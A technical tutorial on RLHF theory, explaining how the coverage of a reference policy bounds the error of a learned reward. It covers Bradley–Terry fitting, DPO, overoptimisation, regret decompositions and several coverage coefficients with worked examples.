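# Coverage and concentrability: when closeness to a reference policy bounds the error of a learned reward

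## Learning a reward from comparisons and optimising a policy against it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train a language model on human judgements. People compare pairs of the model's outputs, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those comparisons, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning theory, coverage, which older work calls concentrability, describes how well data from one source represents the behaviour of another. It matters in RLHF because people compare outputs from an early version of the language model, while the reward model scores outputs from a later one.

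Suppose a reward model agrees closely with human raters on a thousand fresh pairs from the early version of the language model. This is evidence that the reward model is accurate on the kind of text the early version writes. Training then pushes the language model towards higher-scoring text, which may include text that the early version almost never produced and no rater ever saw. We therefore need to know how far the later version can move from the early one before that evidence stops applying.

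A prompt x is the text a user supplies, and a response y is the complete text the model returns. A policy π assigns to each prompt a probability distribution over responses, written π(y|x). Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, but most of the theory treats the whole response as a single action rather than each token as a separate decision. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) defend this simplification in *The Importance of Online Data*, arguing that only the text so far changes during writing, and that each new token changes it in a fully predictable way. The problem is then a contextual bandit, in which the learner receives a context (the prompt), takes one action (the response) and gets a reward. The action does not affect the next prompt.

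Treating each response as a single action makes the set of actions very large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens each, and a million comparisons include at most two million of them. A reward model can be accurate on the rest only by generalising.

### From comparisons to a learned reward

The reference policy, π_ref, is the policy whose responses the raters compare. Usually it is a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard setup, in which each data point starts with a prompt drawn from a fixed distribution. The reference policy produces two independent responses to the prompt, and a rater marks one as better. The dataset consists of n such comparisons, and no labels are added later.

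To turn such labels into a number for each response, one needs an assumption about how raters choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. In its original form every competitor has a positive strength p, and i beats j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gets the modern version by writing each strength as the exponential of an unbounded score. With r* for the true reward, the chance that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

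P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r*(x,y₁)) / [exp(r*(x,y₁)) + exp(r*(x,y₂))] = σ(r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give a coin flip, and a gap of 2 gives the better response an 88% chance. (If real preferences do not follow this formula, the best-fitting reward depends on which policy supplied the responses, as *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves.)

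Developers then fit the learned reward r̂ by maximum likelihood. Among a class ℛ of candidate reward functions, typically all the functions that one neural network can represent, they look for the one that makes the observed labels most probable:

r̂ = the r in ℛ that maximises Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

with the sum running over the dataset, y_w for the winning response and y_l for the losing one. This is ordinary binary classification with the reward difference as the score.

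The formula uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt does not change these differences or the preference probabilities, so no number of comparisons can reveal c(x). A score of 7 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore gives no information about which answer is better.

The shift c(x) does not affect the choice between responses. Within a prompt, it adds the same amount to the reward of every response, which preserves their ranking. Across prompts, it changes the average reward of every policy by the same amount, because the policy does not influence the distribution of prompts. Experimenters fix the shift by convention. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) recentres each reward model so that the starting policy scores zero on average.

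### What the fit guarantees

Since the shift is unknowable, a measure of error should ignore it. The in-distribution reward error, ε², is the mean squared difference between r̂ and r* on responses from π_ref, after shifting r̂ by the constant that minimises this error for each prompt. Huang and colleagues use an equivalent quantity. They take two independent responses to the same prompt from π_ref and average the squared error in the learned reward difference, which equals 2ε².

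Maximum likelihood makes ε² small when n is large. Suppose that ℛ is finite and contains r* (this is the assumption of realisability) and that rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Up to a constant, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

ε² ≲ R_max² · e^(4·R_max) · log(|ℛ|/δ) / n.

(The proof sketch in Huang and colleagues prints the factor in front without the squares, but the terms of their main theorem require them.)

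The last part of the bound, log(|ℛ|/δ)/n, is common to most of statistical learning. If a wrong candidate's preference probabilities differ from the true ones by h in mean square, its chance of fitting n labels as well as the true reward shrinks roughly like e^(−nh). Among |ℛ| candidates, a few may fit that well by chance, but only those with h around log|ℛ|/n or less. The logarithm makes the bound usable for large classes. When the reward is a linear function of d known features, as Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) assume in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, d takes the place of log|ℛ|.

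The exponential factor is specific to comparisons. The argument above bounds the error in preference probabilities, which must still be converted into an error in rewards. This conversion divides by the slope of the sigmoid, and *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies that step as the source of the problem. At a reward gap z the slope is 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)), which is close to e^(−z) for large z, so when one response already beats another almost always, improving it further hardly changes the labels.

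A calculation for a single pair illustrates the sizes involved. The last column gives the approximate number of independent labels on that pair needed to estimate its reward gap with a standard error of 0.5.

| True reward gap | Chance the better response wins | Slope of the sigmoid | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

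The theorem's exponent is larger than the table suggests, partly because the theorem covers the worst case and presumably also because its analysis allows fitted reward gaps of up to 2·R_max. If most pairs from π_ref are close in quality, the typical error is much lower than the bound.

Better data collection can avoid the exponential dependence on the reward range. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) concludes that comparisons should pair responses of similar reward, for the reason shown in the table. Chen and colleagues apply this idea in an algorithm that collects new labels during training and periodically replaces the policy supplying the second response, so that strong responses are compared with other strong responses. The number of labels it needs grows only polynomially with the reward range. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*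 (2026) likewise confines the worst-case slope to a lower-order term, and the main term depends on the slope around the best responses, where it is moderate. The last two results, however, apply to learners that can request new comparisons. With a fixed dataset from π_ref, the learner cannot choose the pairs, and Huang and colleagues regard the exponential dependence as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

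Even without the exponential, a small ε² means only that the error is small on average. This is much weaker than accuracy at every response, which no fit of this kind guarantees. An example from Huang and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. It has one prompt and four possible responses, A to D. Setting n = 1,000 comparisons in their construction makes π_ref produce A half the time, B and C with probability 0.0005 each, and D otherwise. The class ℛ contains two reward functions. Both give A a reward of 1/2 and D a reward of 0. The first gives B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0, and the second swaps these two values.

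Suppose the first candidate is the true reward. There is about a 13.5% chance that neither B nor C appears in the thousand comparisons. The two candidates then have exactly the same likelihood, and the fit may return the wrong one. The wrong candidate's in-distribution error is only ε² = 1/n = 0.001, but a policy that maximises it will always answer C, which has a learned reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The reference policy earns about 0.25 without any optimisation.

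### Optimising against the learned reward

Practitioners know that r̂ is unreliable away from its data, and the standard training objective includes a term meant to deal with this. The new policy maximises

E_π[r̂(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), is the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), in units called nats. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours responses that π_ref rarely gives. The regularisation strength β sets the price of leaving. Because the average runs over π's responses, estimating the penalty during training requires fresh samples from π, though no fresh human labels. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the purpose of the term plainly: it should keep the model near the distribution on which the reward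 model is accurate, and it should also preserve variety in the outputs.

If any policy is allowed, the maximiser has a closed form,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The optimiser takes the reference policy and reweights each response exponentially in its learned reward. At β = 0.1, a response that scores one unit higher than another gains a factor of e^10, about 22,000, in relative probability, whether the extra unit is real or an error of the fit. The shift c(x) drops out here too, since it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same amount.

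Overoptimisation occurs when optimising a policy raises the learned reward while the true reward falls. Measuring it with people is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and optimised policies against them. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the large model's score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve had the form d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. More comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat chance. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the large model's score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their training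 settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and raised the number of comparisons, n, from 600 to 300,000. The highest true reward reached at any level of optimisation grew very slowly, roughly as the square root of log n. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, that form explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for growth in proportion to √n. A plain log n did almost as well (99.0%), so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

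Their theory yields the same rate, with the attainable gain limited by the smaller of the KL budget and log n. It explains the ceiling but not the subsequent fall, because its learned reward is the exact average of the true reward given the data, and optimising such a reward does no harm on average.

### The same fit without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, merges the two stages. It starts from the closed form above and solves it for the reward:

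r(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x).

Every policy is thus the optimal policy for some reward, and one can read that reward off from how much the policy has raised or lowered each response's probability. The awkward term, β·log Z(x), depends only on the prompt. It is a shift of the kind that comparisons cannot detect, and it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Substituting into the Bradley–Terry likelihood leaves a loss in the policy alone:

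−E[ log σ( β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ],

with the average over the dataset. Training the language model on this loss is maximum-likelihood reward fitting under another parameterisation. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the parameterisation excludes nothing: for every reward function there is a policy that expresses it, up to a prompt-dependent shift.

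DPO's implicit reward therefore has the same kind of guarantee. If the class of policies is rich enough, the reward β·log(π/π_ref) will be accurate on average over responses from π_ref, but it may be far off elsewhere. The ratio π/π_ref is the density ratio on which the transfer of error from one policy to another depends. The guarantee also assumes that π_ref is the policy that generated the responses. For public preference datasets, that policy is often unavailable. Rafailov and colleagues recommend fitting a substitute to the preferred responses in that case, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

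DPO and related methods also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements of the outputs as a substitute for true reward, and found that win rates followed the curve Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. This curve had about half the error of a quadratic fit in the KL divergence.

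## How reward error under the reference policy carries over to another policy

The density ratio w(x,y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is how many times as likely a response is under the new policy as under the reference policy. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on a fixed dataset, uses this ratio to bound the error of an estimate on behaviour that is rare in the dataset. The argument is short and does not depend on any facts about language models.

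Let e(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − r*(x,y) − c(x) be the error of the learned reward after the best shift for each prompt, where c(x) is the average of r̂ − r* over π_ref's responses to x. The in-distribution reward error ε² is the average of e² under π_ref. We want to know the average size of e under another policy π.

### Reweighting the error

Write E_x for the average over prompts and E_ref for the average over prompts and π_ref's responses. Then

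E_π[|e|] = E_x Σ_y π(y|x) · |e(x,y)|

= E_x Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · w(x,y) · |e(x,y)|

= E_ref[w · |e|]

≤ √(E_ref[w²]) · √(E_ref[e²])

= √(C^π · ε²).

The second line multiplies and divides by π_ref, which turns an average over π's responses into an average over π_ref's responses, weighted by w = π/π_ref. The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The last line uses E_ref[w²] = E_π[w], which holds because one factor of w converts an average under π_ref into an average under π. This quantity is the coverage coefficient C^π, one of several in use. It equals 1 when π = π_ref and grows as π concentrates on responses that π_ref seldom gives.

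The guarantee on ε² shrinks like 1/n, so we need about a hundred times as many comparisons to get the same bound for a policy with C^π = 100 as for π_ref. Once r̂ is fixed, the inequality holds for every policy at once, including one we picked by looking at r̂.

Huang and colleagues avoid the unknown shift c(x) by pairing each response y from π with a baseline response b from π_ref and measuring the error in the reward difference:

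E[ |(r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,b)) − (r*(x,y) − r*(x,b))| ] ≤ √(C^π · 2ε²).

The shift cancels in each difference, and the factor of 2 arises because the mean squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice the variance. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Pointwise or Pairwise* to convert between the pairwise error and a centred error, in which each reward has its average under π_ref subtracted. The same cancellation can help during fitting. If raters give numerical scores with an offset that varies by prompt, regressing on differences within a prompt removes the bias from the offset, but Lee and colleagues find that it can also increase the variance for linear reward classes.

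The formal version in Huang and colleagues has a larger constant. Their method, like DPO, derives its reward from a policy, and the resulting reward differences between responses can be larger than any true difference. They therefore bound the squared error of clipped reward differences, and removing the clipping multiplies the bound by up to 2V_max/R_max, where V_max is the largest reward difference that the policy class can express.

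We can get a slightly tighter bound if we care only about the policy's improvement over π_ref. The error e averages zero under π_ref for each prompt, so E_π[e] = E_ref[(w − 1)·e], which is at most √((C^π − 1)·ε²). This bound falls to zero as π approaches π_ref.

### One rare response

Suppose there is a single prompt, and π_ref gives one of the responses to it with probability 0.001. The learned reward r̂ is too high by 1 on that response and exact on all the others, so ε² = 0.001 (shifting r̂ by the best constant lowers this only to 0.000999). The policy π gives the rare response with probability p and the other responses in the same proportions to one another as π_ref does.

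| Probability p of the rare response under π | C^π | Average error under π | Bound √(C^π·ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (same as π_ref) | 1 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.01 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 0.1 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

The bound is almost exact at p = 0.5 but loose near π_ref. The tighter bound on the improvement is exact in every row.

The same values of ε² and C^π are also compatible with a much smaller error. Suppose instead that r̂ is off by about 0.032 on every response, too high on half of them and too low on the rest. The mean squared error is still 0.001, but no policy can have an average error above 0.032, whatever its coverage coefficient. A large C^π therefore means that accuracy under π_ref is weak evidence of accuracy under π, not that the learned reward is wrong under π.

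The direction of the error also matters, but the inequality does not account for it. If r̂ were too low by 1 on the rare response, every number in the table would stay the same, but optimising a policy against r̂ would not favour that response. This would lose true reward only if the response was actually good.

### What the inequality assumes

The derivation assumes that both policies receive the same distribution of prompts, so only the responses need reweighting. If the prompts change too, the ratio must include them, and the coefficient can be large even when the policy is still π_ref. For example, it is about 25 if programming questions make up 1% of the prompts in the comparisons and half of those after deployment. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by defining both the reward error and the coverage coefficient separately for each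 prompt. Its results therefore need an error bound for each prompt, whereas maximum likelihood controls only the average error over prompts.

As with DPO's guarantee, the responses in the dataset must also come from π_ref. If another policy μ generated them, ε² is an average over μ's responses and the relevant ratio is π/μ. A policy could then match π_ref exactly and still be far from the data.

Finally, π_ref must give positive probability to every response that π gives. Where it doesn't, the second line of the derivation divides by zero. These responses contribute to the error under π but not to ε², so r̂ may be wrong on them by any amount. Huang and colleagues assume that π_ref gives every response positive probability. A language model formally meets this assumption because its output layer assigns some probability to every token. But common sampling settings discard the least likely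 tokens, and if developers used them to collect the data, the policy that generated the responses gives some possible responses zero probability.

### From reward error to regret

So far the inequality concerns the accuracy of a reward. What developers want is a good policy, and they usually measure its quality by regret, the gap in true reward between a comparator policy π* and the learned policy π̂. Adding and subtracting the learned reward of each policy splits regret into three parts:

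E_π*[r*] − E_π̂[r*] =

(E_π*[r*] − E_π*[r̂]), the underestimation of the comparator,

+ (E_π*[r̂] − E_π̂[r̂]), the comparator's lead under the learned reward,

+ (E_π̂[r̂] − E_π̂[r*]), the overestimation of the learned policy.

If π̂ maximises r̂ over a set of policies that includes π*, the comparator's lead under r̂ is zero or negative, so optimisation never adds to regret through this part. With a KL penalty in the objective the lead can be positive, but it is at most β·KL(π*‖π_ref), the price of being cautious. The other two parts are reward errors. A prompt-dependent shift raises one of them by exactly as much as it lowers the other, so we may use the shifted error e in both. Without a penalty, the change of measure then gives

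regret ≤ √(C^π*·ε²) + √(C^π̂·ε²).

The earlier example with responses A to D shows how unequal these terms can be. π_ref gives A half the time, so a comparator that always answers A has a coverage coefficient of 2. The learned policy always answers C, which π_ref gives with probability 0.0005, so its coefficient is 2,000. The learned reward is exact for A, so the underestimation is zero. The comparator's lead under r̂ is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, and the overestimation is 1 − 0 = 1. Regret is the sum of these three terms, 1/2, and all of it comes from overestimating the learned policy.

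This is the usual pattern, and *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) explains why, deriving the same split for problems with many decision steps. A comparator such as the optimal policy does not depend on the dataset, so if the reward estimates are unbiased, the error in its estimated reward averages out to zero across datasets. The learned policy does depend on the dataset, because training selected it for its high reward under r̂. A response can get a high reward under r̂ by being good or by having a large error in its favour, so r̂ tends to overestimate the learned policy. The paper calls this overestimation a spurious correlation, because the same data determine both the policy and the errors.

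Its illustration uses actions with noisy numerical scores. To take an example with made-up numbers, suppose one response has a true reward of 0.5 and so many ratings that its estimate is nearly exact. A hundred other responses have a true reward of 0 and one rating each, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those hundred estimates is about 2.5 on average, so a policy that takes the highest estimate will almost always choose a response with a true reward of 0. If the policy had picked one of the hundred at random, its overestimation would average zero. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also traces the problem to poor coverage, where uncertainty can make an inferior action look better than the best one.

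The change-of-measure inequality holds for every policy, but selection makes the worst case more likely. The bound on the policy's improvement is exact when the excess weight w − 1 is proportional to the error e. If all responses to a prompt are equally good, every difference in r̂ between them is an error. The KL-penalised optimum then multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(e/β), which is close to 1 + e/β when β is large compared with the errors. This makes the excess weight almost exactly proportional to the error. There is no reason to expect such an alignment for a comparator chosen without using r̂, and its error will often be far below the bound.

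A second difficulty is that C^π̂ depends on the outcome of training, whereas we know C^π* once we have named a comparator. To guarantee before training that a method that simply maximises r̂ will have low regret, we have to assume that π_ref covers every policy that training might produce.

### How much of the error is unavoidable

A better algorithm might conceivably escape the dependence on coverage altogether. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that none can do so in general. Fix a prompt, a reference policy and an error level ε². For any algorithm, and any number C between 16 and the largest coverage coefficient that a policy can have, there exist

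- a learned reward r̂ and a true reward r* whose mean squared difference under π_ref is at most ε², and
- a comparator with a coverage coefficient of at most C,

for which the algorithm's regret is at least ¼·√(C·ε²). The algorithm may use π_ref and r̂ in any way, but it has no access to r*.

The order of the quantifiers matters here because the algorithm is fixed first, and the true reward may then depend on what it does. For example, suppose π_ref gives a common response with probability 0.999 and a rare one with probability 0.001, and r̂ equals 1 for both. The true reward is 1 for the common response and either 0 or 2 for the rare one. In both cases ε² is about 0.001, and r̂ doesn't indicate which case holds. Suppose the algorithm gives the rare response with probability p. If that response is worth 0, the algorithm's regret against π_ref is p − 0.001. If it is worth 2, the algorithm's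 regret against a policy that always gives the rare response is 1 − p. Whatever p is, one of these regrets is at least 0.4995, which is above the theorem's lower bound of 0.25 for C = 1,000.

The general proof follows the same plan. It sets r̂ to zero everywhere and looks at the policy that the algorithm returns. If this policy has strayed far from π_ref, the proof takes π_ref itself as the comparator and chooses a true reward that is low on the responses the algorithm favoured. If the policy has stayed close, the comparator is a mixture of π_ref and the worst-covered policy, and the true reward is high on what the algorithm neglected. (The proof lets the true reward take any real value, although the paper otherwise confines rewards to a range from 0 to R_max. The two-response version stays between 0 and 2.)

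The theorem rules out any algorithm that guarantees regret well below √(C·ε²) on every problem with those values of C and ε². Regret can still be small on a particular problem with poor coverage. If r̂ equals r*, for example, maximising it gives zero regret at any coverage coefficient. The theorem also doesn't describe a single problem on which every algorithm does badly, since always giving the rare response is optimal in the case where that response is worth 2. An algorithm with further information, for instance about which responses have few ratings, may achieve a better guarantee. Huang, Block and colleagues note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, which would make their bounds conservative.

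The lower bound depends on the comparator's coverage but not on the learned policy's. The same paper gives an algorithm that matches this bound up to a constant if one tunes its regularisation to the comparator's coverage and the reward error. In the worst case, poor coverage of the comparator therefore limits what any method can achieve with the data. The additional error from overestimating the learned policy's reward comes from the optimisation method, and a suitable penalty can cancel it.

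## Ways of measuring coverage

C^π summarizes all the density ratios between two policies in one number, without using any information about the rewards. Other coefficients use only the largest ratio, or use assumptions about the reward to weaken the requirements on the data. The same policy can have an infinite coefficient under one definition and a small one under another.

Song and colleagues trace the idea to a 2002 paper by Sham Kakade and John Langford and a 2008 paper by Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) restates a lemma from the 2002 paper about how much a new policy improves on an old one. The improvement equals the sum of the advantages over all steps, averaged over the states and actions that the new policy visits. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the old policy's usual behaviour in the same state.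 The difficulty is that data from the old policy gives the best estimates of these advantages in the states that the old policy visits, and the new policy may visit different ones.

Jia and colleagues' list of work on concentrability begins with Munos in 2003, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2008 paper as the classical source. The 2008 paper analysed fitted value iteration, which repeatedly fits an estimate of long-term reward to a dataset. Song and colleagues credit the paper with the strongest coverage condition in use, a cap on the largest density ratio. In 2023, Zhu, Jiao and Jordan applied coverage to offline learning from comparisons, where the estimate that may be wrong is the learned reward.

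### The largest ratio and the average ratio

The uniform coverage coefficient, C∞^π, is the largest value of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses, while C^π is the average of this ratio under π. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so C^π ≤ C∞^π, and the gap can be large. Suppose π matches π_ref except on one response, which has probability 10^−6 under π and 10^−12 under π_ref. Then C∞^π is a million but C^π is only about 2. The average is the better guide here, because a reward error on that response changes π's expected reward by only a millionth of the error.

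A bound on the largest ratio supports the stronger conclusion that the mean squared error under π is at most C∞^π·ε², whereas C^π limits only the average absolute error.

Both coefficients are infinite if π gives a response that π_ref never gives. When every state and action has its own unrelated reward, data on other responses cannot make up for the missing data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a 2021 theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues that if the optimal policy's coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee doing better than the policy that collected the data. If the coefficient is finite, the number of samples needed grows with the number of states, as one would expect when nothing learned in one state applies to another. Reward models do generalize across responses, so density ratios can make the data look less useful than they are.

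### Comparisons need a baseline

Comparisons cannot determine the shift c(x), so they can only determine how far one policy's average reward lies above another's, and a coefficient for preference data has to measure the error in that difference. For this reason, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) subtract the average reward of a baseline policy in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They recommend choosing as the baseline a policy that supplied one of the two responses in each comparison, because their method then does at least as well as that policy, with high probability.

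This choice also keeps the coefficient small. Let y come from π and b from the baseline ν. The pair (y, b) is

[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] · [ν(b|x)/π_ref(b|x)]

times as likely as it would be if both responses came from π_ref. If ν = π_ref, the second factor is 1. If ν is some other policy, the two factors multiply, and for a single prompt the average ratio for the pair is C^π·C^ν. Two policies with coefficients of 100 thus have a pair coefficient of 10,000. Song and colleagues compare the comparator directly with the learned policy in their analysis of DPO, and their bound on regret grows like C∞·ε. Comparing each policy with π_ref and adding the two errors gives 2·√C∞·ε, which is smaller once C∞ exceeds 4.

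Coverage also depends on which responses are compared with each other, not just on which appear in the data. Suppose half the comparisons are between two answers from one model, half are between two answers from another, and the models never produce the same answer. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer from the second model would not change how well a reward function fits the data. The comparisons therefore give no information about which model is better, unless the reward class links their answers in some way. Mixed pairs occur automatically when raters compare two independent draws from π_ref, as the standard setup assumes, but a dataset assembled from several sources may lack them.

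### Rewards that share features

Suppose the true reward is linear, r*(x,y) = ⟨θ*, φ(x,y)⟩. Here φ(x,y) is a list of d known numbers (the features) that describe the response to its prompt, and θ* is an unknown list of weights. Zhu, Jiao and Jordan's coefficient for this case, in the form that Zhan and colleagues give, has two ingredients:

v = E[φ(x,y) − φ(x,b)], with y from π and b from the baseline,

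Σ = the average of (φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂))(φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂))ᵀ over the compared pairs.

The vector v is the average difference in features between the policy and the baseline. The matrix Σ records how much the compared pairs differ in each direction of feature space. The coefficient is

C_lin = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v),

which is large when v points in a direction in which the compared pairs hardly differ.

Let Δ be the error in the fitted weights. The error in π's average lead over the baseline is ⟨Δ, v⟩, and the mean squared error on the compared pairs is ΔᵀΣΔ. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

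|⟨Δ, v⟩| ≤ C_lin · √(ΔᵀΣΔ).

This bound has the same form as the density-ratio bound but has no term for any individual response. If the compared pairs never differ in some direction, Σ has no inverse. C_lin is then infinite if v has a component in that direction; otherwise, we can leave the direction out of the calculation.

The bound applies only to the error in the policy's average reward, so errors on different responses may cancel. A policy that alternates between two extreme responses can have the same average features as the baseline, and then C_lin is zero even if the learned reward is badly wrong about both.

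Song and colleagues give an example in which the data omit a response but still determine its reward. The example has no prompt and three responses, each with two features. The true reward is 10 times the first feature plus the second.

| Response | Features | True reward | In the comparisons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 0) | 10 | Yes |
| y₂ | (1/2, 1/2) | 5.5 | Yes |
| y₃ | (0, 1) | 1 | No |

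The features of y₂ are the midpoint of those of y₁ and y₃, so every linear reward places y₂ halfway between them. The comparisons establish that y₁ is better than y₂ by 4.5, so y₃ must be worse than y₂ by 4.5.

For a policy that always answers y₃, which is missing from the data, C∞^π and C^π are infinite. Its C_lin is about 2.1 if the data contain y₁ and y₂ equally often and the same mixture serves as the baseline. Under the same conditions, a policy that always answers y₁ has a C_lin of about 0.7. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of C_lin, so learning the value of y₃ takes about nine times as many comparisons as learning the value of y₁.

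Song and colleagues write that a policy trained on such data will shift probability to y₃. But with the weights they print, y₃ is the worst response, and a policy trained on the learned reward would correctly avoid it. Their conclusion holds if we swap the two weights, because the rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10, and training favours y₃, which no rater has seen.

They also simulated this effect. In one simulation, 100 responses had 16 random features each, the true reward was linear in the features, and 10,000 comparisons covered only the first 50 responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50, while the probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. In another simulation, the 500 responses had no features in common, and the comparisons covered half of them. DPO still raised the average probability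 of the responses outside the data, although it had no information about their quality. There was a reason for such an increase to help only in the first simulation, where the responses shared features.

Relying on C_lin means assuming that the true reward is linear in the chosen features, even for responses that nobody compared. We cannot test this assumption with the comparisons. If we add a third feature that equals 1 for y₃ and 0 for the other responses, the fit to the data does not change, but the reward of y₃ can take any value and its C_lin becomes infinite.

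Suppose raters compare answers of 100 and 200 words and prefer the longer ones. A reward linear in length would then rate 300-word answers higher still, by the same amount. But raters might find 300 words tedious, and none of their labels would show it. Neural reward models add a difficulty because nobody specifies their features in advance. A small C_lin computed from the network's internal features is reassuring only if those features capture what makes the uncompared responses good or bad.

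### The worst candidate in the class

Zhan and colleagues extend the idea from linear rewards to any reward class ℛ. For a candidate r, let g = r* − r be the amount by which it undervalues each response. Their coefficient is

C_r = the largest value, over r in ℛ, of E[g(x,y) − g(x,b)] / √(E_data[(g(x,y₁) − g(x,y₂))²]),

or zero if that value is negative. The numerator is the amount by which the candidate undervalues π relative to the baseline. The denominator is its root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. If C_r is small, any candidate that fits the data well must give π nearly as large a lead over the baseline as it really has.

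C_r depends heavily on the class of candidate rewards, as the earlier example with responses A to D shows. The two candidates in that example differ only in that the values of the rare responses B and C are swapped. With π_ref as the baseline and the first candidate as the true reward, a policy that always answers A has C_r = 0 because both candidates give A the same value, although its density-ratio coefficient is 2. A policy that always answers B, the best response, has C_r ≈ 22.

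A policy that always answers C also has C_r = 0, even though the candidates disagree about C as much as about B, because the wrong candidate overvalues C and C_r measures only undervaluation. This is appropriate for a comparator policy, since undervaluing the comparator adds to regret. C_r does not guard against overvaluing the learned policy, which Zhan and colleagues' algorithm prevents by using pessimistic reward estimates.

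We can now put the coefficients in order. When the baseline and both compared responses come from π_ref, and the rewards are linear,

C_r ≤ C_lin ≤ √((C^π − 1)/2) ≤ √((C∞^π − 1)/2).

Zhan and colleagues prove the first inequality. The second follows from the previous section's bound on a policy's improvement over π_ref, with a factor of 2 because the denominator is defined over pairs of responses. By definition, (C^π − 1)/2 is the chi-squared divergence, so C_r and C_lin never exceed its square root. For nonlinear rewards, the chain holds without C_lin. Zhan and colleagues also give the simpler bound C_r ≤ √C∞^π, which also holds when the two responses in a pair come from different policies. Then the ratio is between π and the policy that supplied the first response, and the baseline is the policy that supplied the second.

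Enlarging ℛ can only increase C_r. If ℛ contains every possible function, C_r equals √((C^π − 1)/2), so the average density ratio measures coverage when nothing is assumed about the reward. A smaller C_r requires an assumption that rules out some rewards. The true reward must also be in ℛ (realisability), because otherwise it may differ from every candidate in places the data don't cover.

C_r is also hard to use in practice, because its definition contains the unknown r*. C_lin needs only the features and the two policies.

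### Whole trajectories and single steps

So far each response has been a single action. In problems with several steps, a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions, and the horizon H is its length. The uniform coefficient can be extended to these problems in two ways. The trajectory coefficient, C_traj, is the largest ratio of a whole trajectory's probability under π to its probability under the policy that collected the data. The per-step coefficient, C_sa, is the largest such ratio, at any step, for the probability of reaching a given state and taking a given action there.

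Many trajectories can pass through the same state, so C_sa is never larger than C_traj and can be far smaller. Suppose there are 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and the state is the step number. If the actions in the data were chosen by fair coin flips and π always takes the first action, C_sa is 2 but C_traj is 2^20, about a million. Zhan and colleagues prove that for any C ≥ 1 and any horizon H, some problems have a per-step coefficient of C and a trajectory coefficient of C^H.

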